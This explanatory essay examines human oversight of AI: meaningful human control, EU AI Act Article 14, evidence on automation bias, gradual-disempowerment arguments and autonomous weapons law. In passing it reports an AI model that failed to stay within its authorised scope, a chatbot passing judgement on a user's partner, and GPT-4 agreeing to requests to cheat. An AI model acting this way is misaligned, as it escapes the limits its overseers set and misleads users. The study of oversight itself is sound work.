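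Corroborating a decision is also easier than making one. The statute lets the reviewer use the same data the system used, and online customer reviews can count as supporting evidence. Suppose software recommends firing a waiter for low customer ratings. A manager could read the ratings, agree that they are low and approve the dismissal, even if most of them came from one angry family. She would have to reject the recommendation if she found it misleading, but the law does not require her to ask the waiter what happened.

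## Control: what human oversight requires and how well it works

A manager who approves the waiter's dismissal without asking him anything has a formal say in the decision but little control over it. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard that also requires knowledge, time and power over the system. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners took it up quickly, but few explained what it required of engineers and lawmakers.

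### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply that explanation. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose agoraphobia keeps him from going outside to rescue a neighbour is not responsible for staying in, because he sees the reason to go but cannot act on it. A brainwashed woman is not responsible either, because the reasons she acts on are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and derive two conditions for controlling it.

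They call one condition tracking, which means that the system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A good record is not enough, because the system would also have to behave differently if the reasons or the facts were different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

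The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that other people may rightly hold them to account for it. A weapon can fail this condition even when everyone means well. Its programmers may know its limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody then has both kinds of understanding, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody is in meaningful control.

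Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A commander who confines a weapon to circumstances it can handle may control it better than an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Engineers can also make tracking easier by changing a machine's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might stay under control on a road without them.

Philosophers disagree about whether meaningful human control requires a system to track good reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, since it does what she wants. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) cites the contrary view that a system must track the reasons people ought to act on, not just those that move its user. The first view is better for assigning blame, because the commander's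 control makes her guilty. But it means that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things.

Reasons also differ in how close they are to the action. An AI agent may perfectly follow its user's immediate intentions, such as scheduling a meeting or sending a draft, and still fail to follow her longer-term ones. For example, an assistant that books every meeting she asks for could fill the months in which she meant to write a book. Requiring her approval for each booking would not reveal the problem, because she would approve every one.

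### Which decisions to hand over at all

The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks that this whole discussion starts too late. In *What machines shouldn’t do*, he argues that attempts to secure meaningful control have fallen short because people did not first ask which outputs they should delegate. His answer is that machines should describe and people should evaluate. Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, illustrates this with a program that labels images. It may label a man "solitary" or "loitering", because somebody can check those labels against the picture. It should not label him "suspicious", because that word also says there is something bad about him, and whoever uses it should have to defend it. His main argument runs roughly like this:

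1. People can control a machine's output only if they can find out whether it is right.
2. To find out whether an evaluation is right, people need the considerations behind it, which today's AI cannot give them.
3. So people should not delegate evaluations to machines.

Robbins adds that machines lack the moral agency needed to make evaluations, and that delegating evaluations to them would let them change people's values. Claude's judgments that a user's partner was "toxic" are a good example of what he fears. No test could show how often such judgments are right, and a user who hears enough of them may come to expect something different from a partner.

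Robbins's line between description and evaluation is hard to draw, however. "Loitering" already suggests that the man has no good reason to be there. Developers can also turn an evaluation into a description by substituting something measurable. They can replace "dangerous" with "likely to be arrested within two years", which a court can check, but somebody has still decided that this kind of danger justifies jail. The software that used patients' costs to stand in for their need for care shows how badly such a choice can go. Robbins's rule would at least make people notice that they were making one.

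Limiting machines to descriptions does not make them safe. A Patriot battery destroyed a British jet after classifying it as a missile, which was a descriptive mistake. Robbins is right that people should decide what to delegate before they design oversight, but they would still need the oversight.

### A practical test, and Article 14

These ideas suggest checking for four things before saying that a person controls a decision. A person who lacks any one of them may have no real control, however much they have of the others.

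| Requirement | What to ask | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the person know what the system will do and where it goes wrong? | The Patriot officer who did not realise that a ready launcher would fire |
| Time | Can they judge the case before the decision takes effect? | The Patriot crew that had about one minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado |
| Authority | Can they change the result without putting their own job at risk? | A loan clerk whose bank expects her to follow the score |
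| A working stop | Does the system halt before the harm is done? | An agent that has already spent the money when its owner cancels its password |

The test applies to whoever is supposed to be in control, who is not necessarily the last person to handle the decision. Someone who sets an agent's limits in advance needs time to think when setting them, but may not need to watch the agent act. Delegation presupposes that the agent will stay within those limits, because the person granting authority has not agreed to anything beyond them. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model that, in internal tests, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

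The EU AI Act turns a similar list into law. Article 14 requires the companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border agencies can be exempt.

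Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act therefore covers knowledge, authority and the ability to stop the system fairly well. It covers time less well because it does not set a minimum time for reviewing each case.

Most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 does not apply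 to weapons.

### How well people check machines

Laws like this one assume that people can do the checking. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examined that assumption in 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 relied on the discretion of the official who uses it, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence that any of the three approaches works. Police in London who used live facial recognition, for example, thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. Green worries more that requiring human oversight makes a faulty program look safe enough to adopt and leaves a junior official to take the blame when it fails.

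His evidence is mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program helps child-welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. One evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the program's errors.

Automation bias can be especially dangerous in military decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military targets in an imaginary scenario. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more experience relied on it too heavily, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew the most about AI.

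Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet identified the target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This suggests that training may help, but the researchers accept that they cannot prove it made the difference. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and none of them had to make the decision in combat.

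People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Judges also regularly reject programs' advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override a program's advice on bail. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the program would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the program on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the program lacked, and to have reacted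 less to striking events. Exceptions that a program misses, like Meehl's broken leg, therefore do occur in court, but most judges who think they have spotted one are wrong. A court could use this result to decide which judges' overrides to trust, although judges would probably resist being ranked.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments on people working with many kinds of AI. It reports differences as *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

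The result depended heavily on which was better alone. One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with these results:

| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when the AI has got it wrong. Across all the experiments, performance rose 0.46 above the human's own when the AI was added to a better human, but fell 0.54 below the AI's own when a human was added to a better AI. A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems, as oversight laws usually require. People therefore tend to be worst at checking machines where accuracy gives the strongest reason to delegate.

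Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse, by 0.35, than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure is less secure because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

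Much of the disagreement about oversight comes from making different comparisons. If a court would never let a program decide bail alone, it should compare a judge who has the program with a judge who doesn't, and the program will probably help. If a clinic is willing to let a program work alone, it should compare the program alone with the program plus a doctor, and adding the doctor may make things worse.

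### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer can add more errors than she corrects, even if she leaves nearly all correct decisions alone. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer checks every case and corrects 40 per cent of the errors, which is 200. She also wrongly overturns 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, which is 285.

Errors after review = 500 − 200 + 285 = 585

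She has raised the number of errors by 17 per cent. The reason is that the machine gave her 19 correct decisions to spoil for every error she could fix. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors she corrects and *f* the share of correct decisions she overturns, she reduces the number of errors only if:

*f* < *ce* / (1 − *e*)

With *c* at 0.4 and *e* at 0.05, the break-even value of *f* is 0.02 / 0.95, or about 2.1 per cent. To reduce errors overall, more than half of her overrides must be right, but in the example only 200 of 485 are.

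A human overseer's job gets harder as the machine gets more accurate. If the machine errs in 1 per cent of cases and she still catches 40 per cent of the errors, she improves the overall accuracy only if she wrongly overrides fewer than about one in 250 of its correct decisions. She will probably also catch a smaller share of the errors. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people show more automation bias with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

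The calculation assumes all errors are equally bad. If each error she corrected would have done one and a half times as much harm as each one she introduced, her 200 corrections would outweigh her 285 mistakes. A hospital might therefore want a reviewer who raises many false alarms, as long as she finds some of the tumours the machine missed.

### What the error count leaves out

Supporters of oversight can reply that reviewers not only correct errors but also make a system harder to abuse. A minister who wanted to use benefits software to punish his opponents would need the reviewers' cooperation, and any of them could refuse or call a journalist. Köbis and colleagues found that people refused requests to cheat much more often than GPT-4 did. But reviewers who approve everything don't deter abuse, so this defence works only if they examine the cases.

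Oversight also gives people somebody to appeal to. Reviewing appeals is much more likely to do net good than reviewing every decision, because people who appeal have some reason to think the machine was wrong. If it was wrong in a quarter of appealed cases and a reviewer corrected 40 per cent of those errors, she would do more good than harm as long as she overturned no more than 13 per cent of the correct decisions. The person appealing may also tell her something that was never in the file, such as that the unpaid debt belongs to somebody with the same name.

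Ben Green objects that a right to appeal puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many don't know they can appeal or can't afford to, and a family that loses its benefits may wait months to get them back. This is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, though it doesn't show that people would be better off without a right to appeal.

### Designs that work better

The same reviewer can be useful if she sees different cases. Suppose the machine flags its 1,000 least certain decisions, which include 300 of its 500 errors. If she reviews only those, and her accuracy on both errors and correct decisions is the same as before, she corrects 120 errors and wrongly changes 21 of the 700 correct decisions.

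Errors after review = 500 − 120 + 21 = 401

Errors fall by about a fifth, for a tenth of the work. Similarly, in the MASAI trial, a second radiologist read only the scans with the highest scores. This design depends on the machine accurately estimating when it is likely to be wrong, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models are often overconfident. A careful organisation would also send the reviewer a random sample of the machine's high-confidence decisions.

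People and machines can also divide a job between them, so that the person doesn't repeat the machine's work. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams that did this performed better than other teams. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from an AI that explained its answers, but the researchers do not report that explanations helped teams beat the better of the person or the AI working alone.

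Reviewers also need a manageable workload. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "span of control" from the study of organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise. They want researchers to find out how many agents a person can oversee without getting too tired or making too many mistakes. They also think an agent should question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it, even if the request breaks no rule. But if an agent asks too often, people will learn to click "approve" without reading.

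An organisation can test its reviewers by including cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this with security staff by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If the planted cases include both correct and incorrect decisions, the organisation learns both rates in the formula above and can tell whether its reviewers are helping.

Under Green's proposal, a government agency that wants to use an algorithm must first explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. It may use the algorithm only after the public has had a chance to review this justification and a democratic process has approved it. An agency with a reviewer like the one in the first example would have to redesign her job so that her oversight works, or drop the plan, before anyone lost their benefits.

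## Dependence: whether many reasonable delegations add up to a loss of control

Under Ben Green's proposal, a government agency would justify one algorithm at a time. Every justification could be sound and people could still end up with much less influence over how they are governed, because nobody has to justify the total. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to whole societies. They use the phrase for a loss of human influence that comes about through many small replacements of people by AI, without any single seizure of power. Condensed, the argument has five steps:

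1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people's work, consent and participation.
2. AI can increasingly supply what the systems need from people.
3. Competition rewards whoever replaces people first.
4. As institutions come to need people less, people lose much of their power to make institutions serve them.
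5. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others, until people can no longer reverse them.

No AI has to rebel for this to happen, and nobody has to want it.

In the United States, wages have made up about 60 per cent of national income for a century, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. Companies therefore depend on workers who can quit and customers who can shop elsewhere. Governments depend on people who pay taxes, and on officials and soldiers who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

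The "rentier state", which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue, is the nearest thing to a test of whether people lose influence when they are needed less. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, and they need less from everyone else. Norway complicates the comparison because it has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens and needs their work. The comparison supports the view that being needed helps people keep their influence, but not that they lose it as soon as they aren't needed.

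The fifth step explains why one institution might not rescue people from another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can then afford to live, but the government they rely on for income no longer depends on their work or taxes.

### Two rivals

Much of the argument depends on the third step. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to companies that hand control to AI. In a simple model of how this could happen, two insurers, A and B, use software to settle claims, and each must decide whether to keep paying people to review the software's decisions. Each cell lists A's profit first.

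| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its reviewers, A earns 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them. If B drops its reviewers, A earns 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. So A earns more by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both drop it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

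This result depends on the payoffs in the table, where dropping review always gains a company exactly 1. If dropping review also exposes the company to mistakes that reviewers would have caught, at an average cost of *c* a year, it earns 4 − *c* or 2 − *c*, against 3 or 1 for keeping review. Both companies therefore keep their reviewers if *c* is more than 1. A 5 per cent yearly chance of a mistake that costs 30 would be enough, because the average cost is 1.5 a year.

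That holds only if the insurer pays for its own mistakes. If customers bear 60 per cent of the cost, the insurer's share of the 1.5 falls to 0.6, and it drops review. Liability rules therefore affect whether companies keep human oversight.

The insurers could also agree to keep their reviewers, but each would gain 1 by breaking the agreement. A regulator who caught half of the cheats would need a fine of more than 2 to deter them. Rivals that expect to compete for many years might not need a regulator, since a company that cheats gains 1 this year but loses 1 every year after its rival follows. But each would need to know whether the other was still reviewing claims, and it is hard to distinguish from outside between a reviewer who reads the files and one who approves everything.

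If the software were so good that both companies earned 5 without reviewers, they would have no dilemma and no reason to want an agreement. Customers might gain too, since reviewers often add errors when the machine is better than they are. But the model covers only insurers, so it leaves out the people who had lost their influence over the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs, the more companies will try to get round it, and a country that accepts the cost may fall behind one that doesn't. Armies face similar pressure.

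### Why it is hard to take decisions back

Even extensive delegation might be harmless if people could undo it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count disempowerment as permanent only when people cannot realistically restore their influence. They point out that people who delegate may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the machine, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

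Suppose one of the insurers wants its reviewers back after ten years. It still has the right to decide and can cancel the software contract in an afternoon, but replacing the software is harder. Most of its 40 claims assessors have retired or changed careers, and the rest are out of practice. The software settles 10,000 claims a day, whereas 40 assessors handling 20 each would settle 800. Garages and hospitals have come to expect an answer within minutes. The US Army's Patriot crews had a similar problem once they needed permission to fire, because they often had too little time to ask for it.

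There may also be few new assessors to hire. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it. This can begin before AI is good enough to do the job, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

The insurer could still train new assessors over several years, if it survived the competition in the meantime. A whole society would find this harder, because every insurer would need assessors at once and few people would be left to teach them. The delegation can be reversed in principle, but reversing it gets harder each year it continues.

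### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out growths during colonoscopies. It compared the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

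| Colonoscopies without AI | Patients | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The centres decided by examination date which later patients had AI, so the doctors weren't saving difficult cases for the software.

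But the study was observational, and something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. With the software switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before it arrived. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients probably explains part of the fall, unless the software made detection worse.

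Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to the software's prompts and paid less attention without them, which would probably be easier to correct. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a long period, then test them all without it.

Losing a skill doesn't always matter, as Sharma and colleagues accept in the case of navigating by the stars. But it does matter if doctors lose the ability to spot adenomas, because a doctor who can't spot one unaided can't tell when the software has missed it.

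### AI research at Anthropic

AI companies are delegating more of their own work to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. "Leads" refers to work that Claude carries out still under human supervision.

Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. A model may misjudge how much it contributed, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that its product can do advanced work. If the models overrated Claude by the same proportion in both months, the increase would still be large. But the figure needs checking by people who neither built nor sell the model.

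Kulveit and colleagues had asked for such measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also warned that people might come to need AI to review what AI does, and Anthropic's ratings are a small example of this. The figure supports the second step of the argument for one company and one kind of work, but it gives little evidence about whether Anthropic could reverse the change. Anthropic could test this by withdrawing Claude from one research team for a month and seeing how much of the team's work people could still do and check.

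People might also remain formally in charge while their supervision becomes less meaningful. Sharma and colleagues expect teams of people and AI assistants to outcompete people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If the people in these teams replace their own judgements with the assistant's, as some chatbot users do, the work may drift away from human values.

### Can people still refuse?

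People have delegated important decisions to markets, civil servants and experts for centuries without losing political control. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that these all consist of people, who can strike, resign or leak documents. That distinction is fair, but the history is still relevant because democracies learned to use courts, auditors and a free press to control large organisations that few citizens understood. They could try the same with AI.

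Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. A loss of jobs or influence can also provoke people to organise against its cause. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people must still decide to walk through. People may also act before anything has happened, much as customers withdraw their money when they expect a bank to fail. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could start a political revolt long before AI could do so.

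Jedlička slightly overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they think intervention is still possible. They doubt that resistance would succeed, because companies enriched by AI could spend money on lobbying and changing public opinion. But they say much less than Jedlička about how conflict might change the outcome. The evidence from recent laws is mixed. In 2026, California restricted automated dismissals, while the EU postponed its rules on human oversight.

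Owners and voters also keep the right to refuse. Shareholders could order an insurer to rehire its reviewers, but in the two-rival model they would lose money unless the other insurer did the same. Voters have a better chance because a national law binds both insurers. Such a law is at present the strongest answer to the argument, since it removes the competitive pressure within a country, although it doesn't stop competition from abroad.

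The argument also gives no date, and Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the tipping points are. They quote a 2024 estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control to advanced AI and die out as a result, with most of that risk in the 2030s. The estimate was his personal judgement and doesn't follow from the five steps.

The argument gives no date for the loss of control, so people remaining in charge in any given year doesn't refute it. Its individual steps are easier to test. The second would look doubtful if AI spread widely and wages stayed near 60 per cent of national income, and the third would look doubtful if companies that kept human review also kept their customers.

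### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks, including "loss of human agency and autonomy". This risk covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems reducing human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, be unable to shape their own lives or become mentally enfeebled. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading other experts' anonymous reasons. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

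The experts estimated the probability that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or damage such as the global collapse of democracy. Only experts with relevant knowledge rated each risk, and 127 claimed expertise in loss of agency. Assuming that governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average estimate was above 5 per cent for all 24 risks and above 10 per cent for five. Loss of agency was not among those five, nor among the five that the experts rated most severe if nobody made such efforts.

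The experts worried more about the racing that drives the two-rival model. "Competitive dynamics", which the study defines as AI developers or states rushing to build and deploy AI, tied for the highest severity. The experts gave it a 17 per cent chance of causing catastrophe without new precautions and a 7 per cent chance with them. The drop might mean they think people can restrain competition, which would count against Kulveit and colleagues' pessimism. But Saeri and colleagues caution that risks that started with higher figures had more room to fall.

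These probabilities are opinions, and they may be too high. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The category also fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because it combines society's loss of control with harm to individuals. One expert, for example, justified a rating by citing suicides linked to chatbots.

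The five-year limit probably has the opposite effect, since a slow process could do little damage by 2030 and still be hard to stop afterwards. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern for this reason, predicting that people would neglect it over the next five years, when they might have their best chance to prevent the worst outcomes.

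## Autonomous weapons: the arguments about machines that select and attack targets

Armies, like the two insurers, are under pressure to drop human review if their rivals do, but an army's mistakes kill people. The sharpest dispute is over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Much of the legal thinking about them comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that after a person activates the weapon, its sensors look for a "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of tank, and anything that matches triggers a strike. The person therefore doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

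An autonomous weapon does not need to contain AI. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because no one decides to fire when a person steps on one.

### Who picks the target

| Kind of system | What picks the target | The person's part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person | Steers it and attacks | A drone whose pilot watches its camera |
| Targeting decision support | Software proposes, a person chooses | Approves each strike | Maven, which US forces used against Iran |
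| Defensive system in automatic mode | Software, from whatever approaches | Watches and can halt it | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles |
| Weapon that searches for targets | Software, over an area | Activates it, and may be unable to recall it | Some loitering munitions, which circle until they detect a target |

Only the last two are autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition. The definition excludes a drone that flies itself to a place or keeps following a tank its pilot has chosen, and software that only recommends targets.

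### What is documented and what is alleged

Defensive systems are the best-documented autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. Evidence from recent wars is much less clear, because a video of a drone hitting a truck doesn't show whether a person or a program picked the truck. Anews, reporting on the weapons talks of November 2026, notes that it is often unclear from public information what role people played in an attack.

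In Ukraine, both sides use enormous numbers of drones and jam each other's radio links. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* describes drones that can carry out an attack after losing contact with their operator. Many of these may be finishing an attack on a target that a pilot selected. It is unclear how often drones there choose their own targets, and manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do. In Sudan's civil war, the army and the rival Rapid Support Forces have both used drones heavily, including for long-range attacks on cities, but this is not good evidence that the drones were autonomous.

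The evidence from Gaza and Iran mostly concerns decision support. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials confirmed the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System in Iran to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that Maven helped US forces strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have before.

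On that first day, 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 123 children to more than 170 people. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises what officials told Bloomberg about an internal Pentagon investigation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy dependence on AI. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Its maker, Palantir, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the officials are right, this was a case of automation bias. Their account includes no claim that the software or a missile chose the school by itself.

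### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

International humanitarian law binds whoever launches an attack, whatever weapon they use. Its principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. It also protects soldiers who are wounded, unconscious or surrendering. A tank is a military target by its nature, whereas a bus is one only while it serves a military purpose such as carrying troops. The ICRC thinks the risk of an unlawful strike is much lower when the targets are tanks, warships and missiles than when they are buses or people. A civilian who steals rifles from a base may be a lawful target during the theft if he is helping the enemy, but not if he wants the rifles for himself. A sensor may fail to distinguish a soldier laying down his weapon from one about to raise it.

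Recognising combatants is even harder where they are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people are combatants, and that a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of civilians. It would flag 95 of the combatants, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 civilians.

Share of flagged people who are combatants = 95 / (95 + 495) = 95 / 590 ≈ 16%

Although the system is "95 per cent accurate", 84 per cent of the people on its list are civilians. A commander who hears the accuracy figure might expect 95 per cent of them to be combatants. For the list to be 90 per cent combatants, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 940. Better intelligence about where to look also helps. If half of the 10,000 people were combatants, the original classifier would produce a list that was 95 per cent correct. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use for judging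 a target list without an estimate of how many combatants there were to find.

The principle of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to spare civilians. They must verify the target, choose the weapon and method that will do the least harm, warn people if circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Machines can help with some of this, for instance by watching a street until it is empty. But the ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. The law may require a slower weapon if it would have let a person stop the strike.

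Proportionality forbids an attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker expects. Suppose that destroying a bridge would probably kill five people in the houses beside it. On Monday an enemy brigade is about to cross, and the attack may be lawful. By Wednesday the brigade has crossed elsewhere, and the same attack would be a crime. The difference is how much destroying the bridge would help the commander's plan, which no sensor can detect. A camera on the weapon would show the same bridge and houses on both days.

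A commander could send the weapon that information, but somebody would still have to turn it into a rule. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so engineers can't calculate the point at which the deaths become excessive. They also can't test a program properly. An investigation may later show whether a man the classifier labelled a combatant was one, but if two experienced officers disagree about whether five deaths were excessive, nothing that happens later settles who was right. This is the main reason proportionality is the hardest of the three principles to automate. The attacker must also count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its electricity.

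Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that the commander makes the judgement before switching the weapon on, so the machine doesn't need to make it. The ICRC agrees about the timing, but adds that the judgement must cover every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. A commander can probably do this for a weapon active for ten minutes over open sea, but a week over a city would involve too many possible strikes to consider.

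### The case against

Whether an attack on a person is lawful depends on facts that can change within seconds. A weapon working from a general profile is likely to miss those facts, and the person who activated it can't foresee them all. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. A swarm that couldn't recognise surrender might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none. The ICRC also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire such weapons. Its legal objection is much weaker for weapons that attack only missiles or tanks, and it does not ask for a ban on those.

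Other critics think that killing by machine would be wrong even if the machine never misidentified anyone. Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics of robotics at The New School in New York, argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the reasons for it. The argument from dignity runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody may deliberately kill a person unless some human being has recognised that person's life as having value and judged that there is sufficient reason to end it.
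2. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no human being has made that judgement about them.
3. So the weapon wrongs the people it kills, including lawful targets.

L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* lists the loss of dignity, human agency and moral responsibility among the main objections raised at an ICRC meeting on autonomous weapons. The Catholic Church takes a similar position. Pope Leo XIV wrote in May 2026 that the decision to use lethal force "cannot be delegated to opaque or automated processes", according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

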